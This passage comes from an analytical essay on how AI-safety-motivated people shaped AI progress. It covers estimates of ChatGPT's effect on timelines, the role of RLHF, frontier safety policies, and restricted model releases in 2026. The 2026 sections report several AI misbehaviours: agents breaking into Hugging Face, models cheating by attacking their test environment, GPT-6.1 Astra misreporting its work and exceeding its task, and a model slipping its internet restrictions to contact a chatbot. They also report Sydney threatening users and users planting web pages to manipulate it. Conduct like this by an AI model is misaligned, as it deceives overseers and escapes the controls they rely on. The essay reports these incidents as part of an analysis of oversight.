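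Christiano's main objection was that if one gave OpenAI's existence, Google's caution, the transformer and GPT-3 similar amounts of credit, the total would far exceed all the variation in AI investment. A later comment pointed out that this was too strict, because when causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically swings by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

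Another commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high. At $300,000 per person, plus twice that for equipment, $50 billion would mean a single company hiring some 55,000 people in a year. The commenter suggested $50 billion for all the major companies together. If Habryka's $10 billion figure is right, a lower total would strengthen his case, because the $10 billion would be a larger share of it.

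If progress kept pace with spending, 2 to 5 per cent more investment for a year would speed up progress by 7 to 18 days. Christiano guessed less than a week, because extra money usually buys less than the money before it. He estimated one to two weeks for a more general rise in investment, and one to four weeks for the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT. Habryka put the effect closer to 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly into building AGI, and so have three to five times the effect of other AI investment. He also thought there was a small chance that the launch had made the race far worse.

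| Who guessed | What would have been absent | Delay to powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | his own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | a few days |
| Christiano | 2–5% of investment, for one year | under 1 week |
| Christiano | 2–5% of total investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | the release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | the release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Multiplying Christiano's estimate of 1 to 4 weeks by 3 to 5 gives 3 to 20 weeks, which contains Habryka's whole estimate. So most of their disagreement could be about how much more dangerous a dollar is when spent on AGI. Neither had data on that, and Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about it.

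GPT-4's release date offers another check on these figures. Christiano thought ChatGPT had exposed a large gap between what language models could do and what people believed they could do, and that GPT-4 would probably have exposed it anyway. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he is right, ChatGPT made the public aware of the gap roughly 15 weeks sooner. Habryka's upper figure would then hold only if each week of earlier excitement brought powerful AI about a week closer. That seems too high, since chip factories and many research projects had schedules that did not depend on ChatGPT. But without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have sold GPT-4 quietly to programmers, and the gap could have lasted longer.

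Christiano's estimate of a few days for his own work is even rougher, because it rests on a percentage he called a wild guess. Over four years, 0.2 per cent is about 3 days and 0.5 per cent is about 7.

Ngo objects to this reasoning because early progress compounds, as Christiano himself has argued. But compounding alone doesn't increase the time saved. If something doubles every year and gets a three-day head start, it reaches every later level three days early. The early work could shift the dates by much more only if it raised the rate of growth, perhaps by attracting investors who would otherwise have stayed away. Habryka suspected that ChatGPT had done this. Christiano also suggested that the number of new people entering the field might matter more than the dates.

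### Was it RLHF or the chat window?

Christiano thought that even if ChatGPT was worth $10 billion, RLHF deserved only part of the credit. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT as a conversational assistant for ordinary users, that it was easy to access, and that few people had noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3. He also thought supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

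OpenAI had accidentally provided something close to a test of how much full RLHF helped. Its model text-davinci-002 had supervised fine-tuning, including on its own outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. Its successor, text-davinci-003, had full RLHF, and OpenAI released it a couple of days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement from 002 to 003. A commenter who had tried to hold conversations with 002 found ChatGPT far better on its first day. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as 003, but more annoying and with a worse interface.

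Comparing the two models is a poor experiment because OpenAI may have changed the underlying data between them, and 002 had already benefited from human ratings. Some people would call 002's training a form of reinforcement learning, in which case the comparison reveals little about training without it. WebGPT and InstructGPT offer cleaner comparisons, and in both, training on human preferences beat imitation by a clear but not enormous margin.

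Free access and a chat window weren't enough to make a chatbot popular. In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on the web for anyone in the United States, and it made little impression. Christiano thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were weaker. Habryka blamed their tendency to say embarrassing things, which he thought RLHF was much better at preventing.

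In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for Bing, which sometimes called itself Sydney. It threatened some users and told a New York Times reporter to leave his wife for it. Gwern Branwen, a writer known for his essays on scaling, guessed from its behaviour that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, using supervised fine-tuning on chat transcripts. Habryka took this as strong evidence for his side. He thought Sydney was "economically unviable", and if Gwern was right, the lack of RLHF explained why.

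Ngo goes further and states as a fact that Sydney had no RLHF. But Gwern was an outsider, and another part of his guess suggests that the lack of RLHF was not the only problem. He thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly even by the standards of supervised fine-tuning. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and the LaMDA of early 2022 did not, even though neither had RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users deliberately planted pages for it to find. ChatGPT could not be attacked this way. Sydney and ChatGPT differed in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about the effect of any one difference.

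Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, its failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's. Microsoft first tried a cruder fix, limiting users to five turns per conversation because long conversations seemed to trigger the failures. Christiano expected companies to use this sort of fix. It kept the product on the market but made it less useful.

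A commenter who admitted to being fairly uninformed took the most sensible position in the thread. The commenter thought that RLHF improves a model's good answers only slightly but does a lot to prevent bad ones, and that a large company decides whether to release a chatbot mostly by how bad its worst answers are. This would explain why Christiano saw small differences on ordinary tasks while Habryka saw a large one in the market. It would also mean that RLHF mattered most to companies with reputations to lose, such as Google and Microsoft.

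### What the delay bought

Amodei's "few months" is about right as an estimate of how much earlier releasing Claude would have started the race, if Claude would have had the same effect as ChatGPT. That is far from certain, because Anthropic was an obscure company with limited computing power. Christiano and Habryka were instead estimating the effect on when powerful AI arrives. On Christiano's figures, a 15-week shift in the excitement would change that date by 1 to 4 weeks, so a three-month shift would change it by about 1 to 3.5 weeks. On Habryka's figures, a three-month shift would change it by roughly 7 to 14 weeks.

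Building Claude may have partly undone the benefit of keeping it private. If Hao is right about the rumour, Claude hastened ChatGPT's release without ever appearing in public. In March 2023 one reader of Anthropic's strategy document gave about a 30 per cent chance that ChatGPT existed largely because someone at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Given the line of work from WebGPT, the demonstration is unlikely to have shaped ChatGPT's design, but it could quite plausibly have affected the timing. Others answered that OpenAI had chosen to launch, and that Anthropic deserved credit for resisting the temptation to do the same. Both points seem fair to me, since a laboratory can hold back a release and still put pressure on its rivals by what it builds.

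The extra months also mainly helped people who knew about them. Anthropic could test Claude and work on Constitutional AI, but governments, schools and most other researchers did not know they had been given time to prepare, and nothing suggests that they used it.

Anthropic's decision hurt it commercially, because OpenAI got the users and ChatGPT became the household name. Altman testified to the US Senate about AI in May 2023, two months before Amodei. Someone who considers Anthropic the more careful company could reasonably call this a loss for safety, because OpenAI gained money and more influence over how the public and politicians understood AI. But Perrigo found that the decision had given Amodei more credibility than Altman among many people who worried about AI safety. The commercial damage wasn't permanent. Fortune describes Anthropic as one of the fastest-growing businesses in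 the world, though Claude is less widely recognised than ChatGPT.

Amodei compares his position in 2022 to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would do best by cooperating but each gains by betraying the other. Anthropic had cooperated by waiting to release a model, without knowing whether other laboratories would do the same. It had also decided to stop waiting as soon as another laboratory released a comparable model, so the least patient laboratory would determine when they all released. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4.

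## Safety policies and restricted releases, 2023–2026

When Anthropic kept Claude private in 2022, it had no published rule for such decisions. It published one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had policies too, and by 2025 twelve companies had them. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each restricted, delayed or cancelled the release of a strong model, although their policies did not always require this.

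### How a frontier safety policy works

In a frontier safety policy, a developer names dangerous capabilities that future models might have and sets thresholds for them. It tests new models for these capabilities and promises safeguards or limits if a model crosses a threshold.

OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the threshold for "Critical" hacking ability. A model meets it if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

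In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks models to write attacks on known software flaws. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI worried that it had seen some of the material in training. The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

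Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It produced a file that could run commands on a computer when opened in the browser, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. This conclusion required judgement because the definition does not specify how many systems count as "many", but the evidence for it was strong.

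Anthropic's policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-3, which Anthropic first applied in May 2025, is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It includes classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards much stronger models would need.

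### Who drew on whom

The idea owed much to ARC Evals, a small safety organisation that Beth Barnes ran within Christiano's Alignment Research Center and that later became METR. ARC Evals had been working on conditional commitments of this kind and advised Anthropic on its policy. Almost all the people who designed the first frontier safety policy were therefore motivated by concern about AI safety.

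Anthropic (2026) says it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to have better safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. That is accurate for OpenAI, which announced in October 2023 that it was working on a policy and published it in December, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. But Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy.

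The order of publication suggests that Anthropic influenced the other two, but governments were also asking for such policies. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. It suggested including "responsible capability scaling", a name close to the one Anthropic had chosen a month earlier. DeepMind published its framework a few days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to write one. They included Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, none of which was founded out of fear of AI. People worried about AI safety did most of the design work, and governments did much to spread these policies to companies that had shown little interest.

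The companies copied the format of these policies more readily than the commitments in them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so unrealistic criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

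Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing serious steps like pausing development. Several measured a model's danger relative to what competitors had already released, which would let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. Some companies had already weakened their commitments between versions without clearly explaining why. Stelling and colleagues' scores measure written promises, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. But outsiders can learn very little about what a company will do from a promise that leaves it free to do anything.

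### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic said in its original safety policy that it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. On 24 February 2026 it published version 3.0 of the policy without that commitment. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told the press it made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

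In its longer explanation, Anthropic wrote that capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out. The results remained unclear, partly because such trials take so long that stronger models have appeared by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it concluded that such unclear evidence would not.

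Anthropic also thought that no company could meet the strictest requirements of its safety policy alone. The research organisation RAND says that securing model weights against the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but said this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

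Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place, but moved some future ones, such as high security for model weights, to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, which outside reviewers will examine in some circumstances.

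The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who had followed the policy closely felt that Anthropic had broken its word. He asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic's defenders answer that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if competitors had not made similar promises. But one critic says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, often when he complained that Anthropic was advancing AI capabilities. If so, the promise earned Anthropic the trust of people who might otherwise have opposed it for more than two years.

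Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, since a careful company that stops alone may lose its lead to a careless one. But this was as true in September 2023, when Anthropic promised to pause. By 2026 it had far more to lose by pausing, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when it has a lot to lose. In Anthropic's favour, it published its reasons, whereas other companies had weakened their policies without clearly explaining why. OpenAI had also added an exception in April 2025 that allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

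### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026, six weeks after dropping the promise, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

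In the report it published with the model, Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to restrict the release. So the company was less bound by its own rules than before, but still willing to restrain itself. The restriction cost Anthropic sales, but also gave it an impressive demonstration for some of the world's largest buyers of AI.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. On 6 August, OpenAI's staff concluded from new tests that they could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its Astra model, and the company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

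On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, the highest in its policy, and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. It offered Astra to a limited set of organisations two days later, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. Only a small group of testers initially received the most advanced hacking functions, with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue to follow. The Critical classification therefore delayed the model by weeks rather than months, and OpenAI itself decided when to end the delay.

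OpenAI presented evidence that it had used the time well. In a test that used tricks to get round the models' training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face attack, the company gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in this way in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date but also found the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

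The British government's AI Security Institute, by contrast, found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web reported that Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off. Both sets of results can be correct, because OpenAI had prepared Astra with the Hugging Face attack in mind, and the model may have learned to behave well in situations that resemble it and less well in others. That possibility is a good reason not to let a company decide from its own tests when a model is safe to release.

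OpenAI also had a commercial reason to restrict access to Astra's hacking capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales of AI for defending against hackers as a critical source of revenue and made them a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Limiting Astra's hacking capabilities to trusted customers keeps them away from criminals and also makes them a premium product.

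### GPT-6.1 Astra, Gemini and Muse

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the model in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its assigned task without asking.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off. OpenAI wants a model to keep working when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better at this than earlier models. But a persistent model is also more likely to find a way round an obstacle that someone put there deliberately. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI hopes to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier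 AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, still listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models the company was holding back.

This decision differs from the others because OpenAI based it on the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. It is quite good evidence that safety staff could stop a planned launch. Commercial interest could also explain the decision, since customers won't keep paying for an agent that lies about its work. The decision also came at an awkward time, because on 20 September a different OpenAI model had got round the restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The company then halted training and the use of tools for its most capable models until it had better protections.

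Two companies with different origins also held models back that month. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and initially restricted access to it. Google had also given its first chatbot, Bard, to selected testers before the public in 2023, which weakens the evidence that it had become more cautious. Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

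### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access like that of its employees. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would too. No other laboratory in this history followed another so quickly or openly.

Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR see private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small operations outside their developers' control, but could not make them hard to shut down. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, investigate on site for a total of six days. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026),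 they had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work Greenblatt described as often wrong or overconfident. Evaluators with employee-level access would have time to do more of the analysis themselves.

Anthropic carried out most of its promise within five weeks. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and a level of access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to.

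Anthropic had earlier sought much more control over what evaluators could publish, but gave way during negotiations. Its other partners still have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. METR has since published reviews of the misalignment and automated research sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

In October OpenAI fired three safety employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so his departure hurt its work with outside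 evaluators, whatever the reason for it.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, each with a much narrower task than Altman's words had suggested:

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models work secretly against their developers | four months; OpenAI approves which staff it can approach |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | narrower than METR's own proposal |
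| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | six weeks; OpenAI approves models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | the inner workings of models in training | mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

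Some of the terms are better than the critics suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from an employee that it can't establish independently only if OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses. The investigations are useful and the people doing them are capable, but the work falls short of what Altman promised. Korbak called the promise an overstatement that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". By the end of November, Anthropic had largely kept its pledge with one evaluator, while OpenAI had kept part of its own.

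### Copying, incidents or self-interest

The order of events rules out some simple explanations of the restraint in 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its promise to pause |
| April | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview |
| June | Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI by this month |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra |
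| 12 September | Amodei and Altman promise embedded evaluators |
| 28 September | News that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord |
| 30 September | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access |
| November | California sues OpenAI, which names its four assessors |

Anthropic restricted Mythos three months before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have been the reason, and Anthropic's own policy did not require the restriction. Fear of liability is a more plausible alternative to the safety motive, because any company would worry about being blamed if criminals used its model to attack banks or hospitals. But Anthropic differed from other companies in that it was looking for this kind of danger and had a plan for giving defenders a head start.

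With Astra, the effects of the attack are easier to separate from those of OpenAI's own policy. In response to the attack, OpenAI immediately paused some of its training, before it had the test results that worried it in August. It also responded by cutting its training systems off from the live internet. The formal slowdown followed from the test results and a policy that OpenAI had first published in 2023, so it might well have happened without the attack. OpenAI gave the strongest functions to selected defenders first, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. No published evidence shows that OpenAI copied Anthropic, and two companies facing the same danger could easily have thought of the same precaution.

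The evidence that laboratories copied each other is strongest for embedded evaluators, although the attack had created the demand for them. Altman adopted Amodei's proposal on the day Amodei made it. The idea then spread beyond the companies with safety-motivated founders. Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September, which encouraged developers to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Competition law may explain why companies follow each other in public instead of making an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of this law deters laboratories from cooperating directly on safety, since a joint decision to delay products can look like a cartel. A chief executive who makes a promise and waits for rivals to match it runs less legal risk.

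A company can quickly match a rival's promise, then spend months deciding how little that promise requires. In November, OpenAI said that its assessments supported its commitments under the accord. According to Mowshowitz, it did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge.

Statutes probably had less effect on the releases themselves. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it, a trivial sum for companies of this size. Such laws, like the European Union's code of practice, make it harder to abandon safety policies altogether, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. Lawsuits are a more serious threat. In the week of the GPT-6.1 Astra news, a Senate subcommittee was preparing a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models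 without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Even without fearing human extinction, OpenAI's executives had reason to think that releasing a deceptive agent that month would be a mistake. California's suit came too late to have influenced their decision about the release.

Meta is the best test of how a company without safety-motivated founders would act, because Google's AI laboratory has been led since 2023 by Hassabis, who is one such founder. Meta delayed a model even though its chief executive did not want to slow the industry down. This suggests that by September 2026, ordinary prudence was enough to make a large company hold back a model it thought dangerous. It doesn't show that Meta would have been as careful in April, before the attack had made such dangers familiar.

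OpenAI would probably have written a safety policy before long even without Anthropic. It had withheld GPT-2 in 2019, its charter warned of a race without time for precautions, and the British government was asking for such policies. If nobody had feared advanced AI, companies would presumably still have restricted models that could break into banks, perhaps only after the first disaster, but they would have had much less outside expertise to draw on. METR grew out of Christiano's research centre, and Apollo Research also began as an attempt to detect AI systems that deceive their developers. When the laboratories suddenly needed credible outsiders in September 2026, almost everyone available had spent years preparing for that work because they feared what the laboratories were building.

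## What the cases show about influence when compared

The table applies the four questions asked about Mara, the invented researcher at Alder, to the real cases. The last column describes a hypothetical world in which nobody who feared advanced AI went to work on it.

| Case | Was the motive safety? | What the actors did | Did laboratories adopt it? | If nobody had shared the fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
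| Founding DeepMind and OpenAI | Partly | Founded, funded and staffed them | Google bought one and Microsoft funded the other | Fewer early companies aiming at AGI |
| Withholding GPT-2 | Mostly | Delayed the full release by nine months | A few developers, briefly | Full release at once |
| GPT-3 | Partly; Amodei also wanted a lead | Amodei pushed for one very large training run | Widely, after ChatGPT | A similar model later, probably from Google |
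| Closed release | Mixed with commerce | Gave staff a safety reason for secrecy | Yes, for most of the strongest models | Much the same |
| RLHF | Yes | Christiano, Irving, Leike and others made it practical | All three laboratories by 2022 | Other ways of training models to follow instructions |
| Gopher | Yes for Irving; rivalry for DeepMind | Irving started it with Rae | Yes | Later, with no GPT-3 to answer |
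| ChatGPT | Doubtful for the launch | Schulman's team built it out of earlier projects | Google and others rushed to match it | A popular chatbot later |
| Keeping Claude private | Probably | Amodei waited a few months | No | No Claude to keep private |
| Safety policies | Yes | ARC Evals and Anthropic designed the first | Twelve companies by 2025, often with weaker promises | Later and vaguer |

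### Origins, timing and direction

The evidence is strongest on where methods came from. In 2017, five years before their laboratories had chatbots, Christiano and his co-authors described RLHF and explained why they wanted it. ARC Evals was working on conditional safety commitments before any company published a policy containing them. Neither claim depends on what the people involved now say about themselves.

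Adoption is also well documented. Laboratories usually kept the part of an idea that customers or investors would have wanted anyway. They kept RLHF but did much less with debate and the other methods it was supposed to lead to. OpenAI kept its models private but gave up releasing their weights in stages. Anthropic kept its safety policy but dropped the promise to pause. Exceptions include Anthropic's decisions to hold back Claude in 2022 and Mythos in 2026. But safety-motivated people generally had more influence over which methods existed than over what companies did with them.

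Timing is harder to establish, since nobody can observe when Google would have built GPT-3 without OpenAI. The best available check is how far behind an independent effort was. Google's FLAN, a model that follows instructions, came out in 2021, before InstructGPT, so without OpenAI such models would probably have been delayed only briefly. Nobody else was close to building a language model as large as GPT-3 in 2020, so that delay could have been long.

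People who agree on the timeline can still disagree about whether the effect on safety was good or bad. ChatGPT's release gave governments an earlier warning, but it also gave companies an earlier reason to race. How much each matters depends on what governments do with the warning and how hard the remaining safety problems are, and neither is known yet.

### When "someone else" is another safety researcher

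In 2022 OpenAI had ChatGPT, Anthropic had Claude and DeepMind had Sparrow. Safety-motivated researchers had helped to build all three, and those at each lab could point to the other two labs as proof that a chatbot was coming anyway. Ngo objects to this argument and describes the situation as a coordination failure among people who had the same fears.

An engineer who resigned from WebGPT in 2021 would probably have changed nothing, because OpenAI would have found a replacement. But that doesn't excuse the engineers as a group. Anyone defending the whole group has to name a competitor that did not share their fears about AI safety and say how far behind OpenAI it was.

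Meta, Character.AI and Google all had chatbots by September 2022, so such competitors did exist. The public would therefore probably have had chatbots soon anyway, as the excuse claims. But the excuse is weak when applied to the frenzy of investment, because none of those companies had set one off.

OpenAI's version of the excuse was weaker still, because Anthropic had decided not to go first and DeepMind never released Sparrow. OpenAI's leaders may not have known this, since Anthropic had not announced its decision. A public promise from Anthropic might have removed the excuse, but OpenAI would also have learned that it could have the market to itself for a while.

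A leader has less right to the excuse than a junior engineer, because other people copy leaders. In *What just happened?*, Ngo suggests that people should choose as if choosing for a much wider group, partly because others will imitate them, their choices set norms, and people who think alike tend to decide alike. One commenter doubted that human decisions are connected closely enough for this to change much. Another thought that if everyone who feared AI had stayed out of the laboratories, nobody at the top would have been willing to speak about extinction. Ngo's rule helps a person decide whose choices to count, but it doesn't settle which outcome is better.

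The test also has to apply to benefits. Anyone who says that somebody else would have built ChatGPT should also ask whether somebody else would have done the safety work. One commenter accused people who think that speeding up AI makes it safer of "a kind of accounting fraud", for taking credit for the good effects while treating the bad ones as inevitable. A sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum applied the test to safety research, arguing that companies would have paid for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) anyway because customers dislike a black box, and that films had spread the idea of dangerous machines since *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 1968. The sceptic probably underrates how early the safety researchers started.

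### How many years?

Christiano and Habryka estimated the effect in weeks because they were mostly discussing a single launch. Estimates for the whole language-model paradigm are in years, and they are based on much less evidence.

The longest estimate comes from a LessWrong commenter in 2023, who guessed that without OpenAI, something like ChatGPT would have arrived three to seven years later. The commenter began with two deliberately unrealistic worlds. In one, the price of computing alone determines when AGI arrives, so OpenAI only gives people more warning by building language models early. In the other, AGI depends on a series of discoveries, and making one of them early brings forward everything after it. The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second, because few organisations were in a position to try scaling up GPT-2 or using RLHF, and fewer would have chosen to. The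 commenter reached the figure by "eyeballing" and asked for better ones.

Three to seven years after ChatGPT would be late 2025 to late 2029. The later dates are hard to believe, because Google already had Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, in January 2020, four months before OpenAI published GPT-3. Another participant in the 2023 discussion thought that Google and others were only about six months from releasing chatbots. But that estimate leaves out only OpenAI's releases and assumes that everyone had still learned the lessons of GPT-3.

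In 2026 a commenter on Ngo's essay estimated that the whole AI safety community had accelerated AI progress by 24 to 48 months at most. The commenter argued that laboratories with no connection to the community had been using more and more computation since 2012, so someone would have scaled up language models before long. This is a sound reason to expect a limit, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be four years rather than two or six.

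The two estimates don't fit together well, because the estimated delay from removing the whole community is shorter than the one from removing OpenAI alone. The community includes the people who founded and staffed OpenAI, so removing all of it should cause at least as long a delay, unless the rest of the community was slowing AI down. If both commenters are right, the answer lies between three and four years. But they may have been estimating different things, since the first estimated the delay to a chatbot and the second the delay to AI capabilities in general.

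A third account, also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a work of fiction in which nobody worries about AGI, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Cloud companies sell language models as dull infrastructure, and the models take over back-office work in 2025. Few people outside the companies notice the next round of scaling. By early 2027, the companies are running models at the level of an imagined GPT-6 on their own systems, and safety becomes urgent only after people have handed over much of the world's infrastructure.

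The story's author says that none of this is evidence, but it is still useful for showing that a world that starts later need not finish later. However, the quiet world catches up partly because of a convenient invention. In the story, the Dutch company ASML licenses its machines for making advanced chips to several other firms, which makes chips more plentiful. Without that detail, the quiet world would probably have stayed behind for longer.

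All three accounts leave open what people would have done with the extra time. One participant in the 2023 discussion thought that most safety research from before language models had been a dead end, because it assumed that AI would behave more like a computer program than a human mind. If so, the useful period for research begins when language models arrive, and bringing both them and AGI forward by three years takes away little useful research time. The commenter who had proposed three to seven years guessed that AGI follows language models after a fairly predictable interval, so OpenAI would have moved both dates together. Christiano's experience offers some support for the view that useful safety research had to wait for language models, since he found that debate needed much stronger models than he had expected. But extra time can also help governments, which can write laws and train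 inspectors before language models arrive.

### The overhang argument

Some people thought that faster progress would be safer because it would use up an overhang. Numbers make the argument easier to follow.

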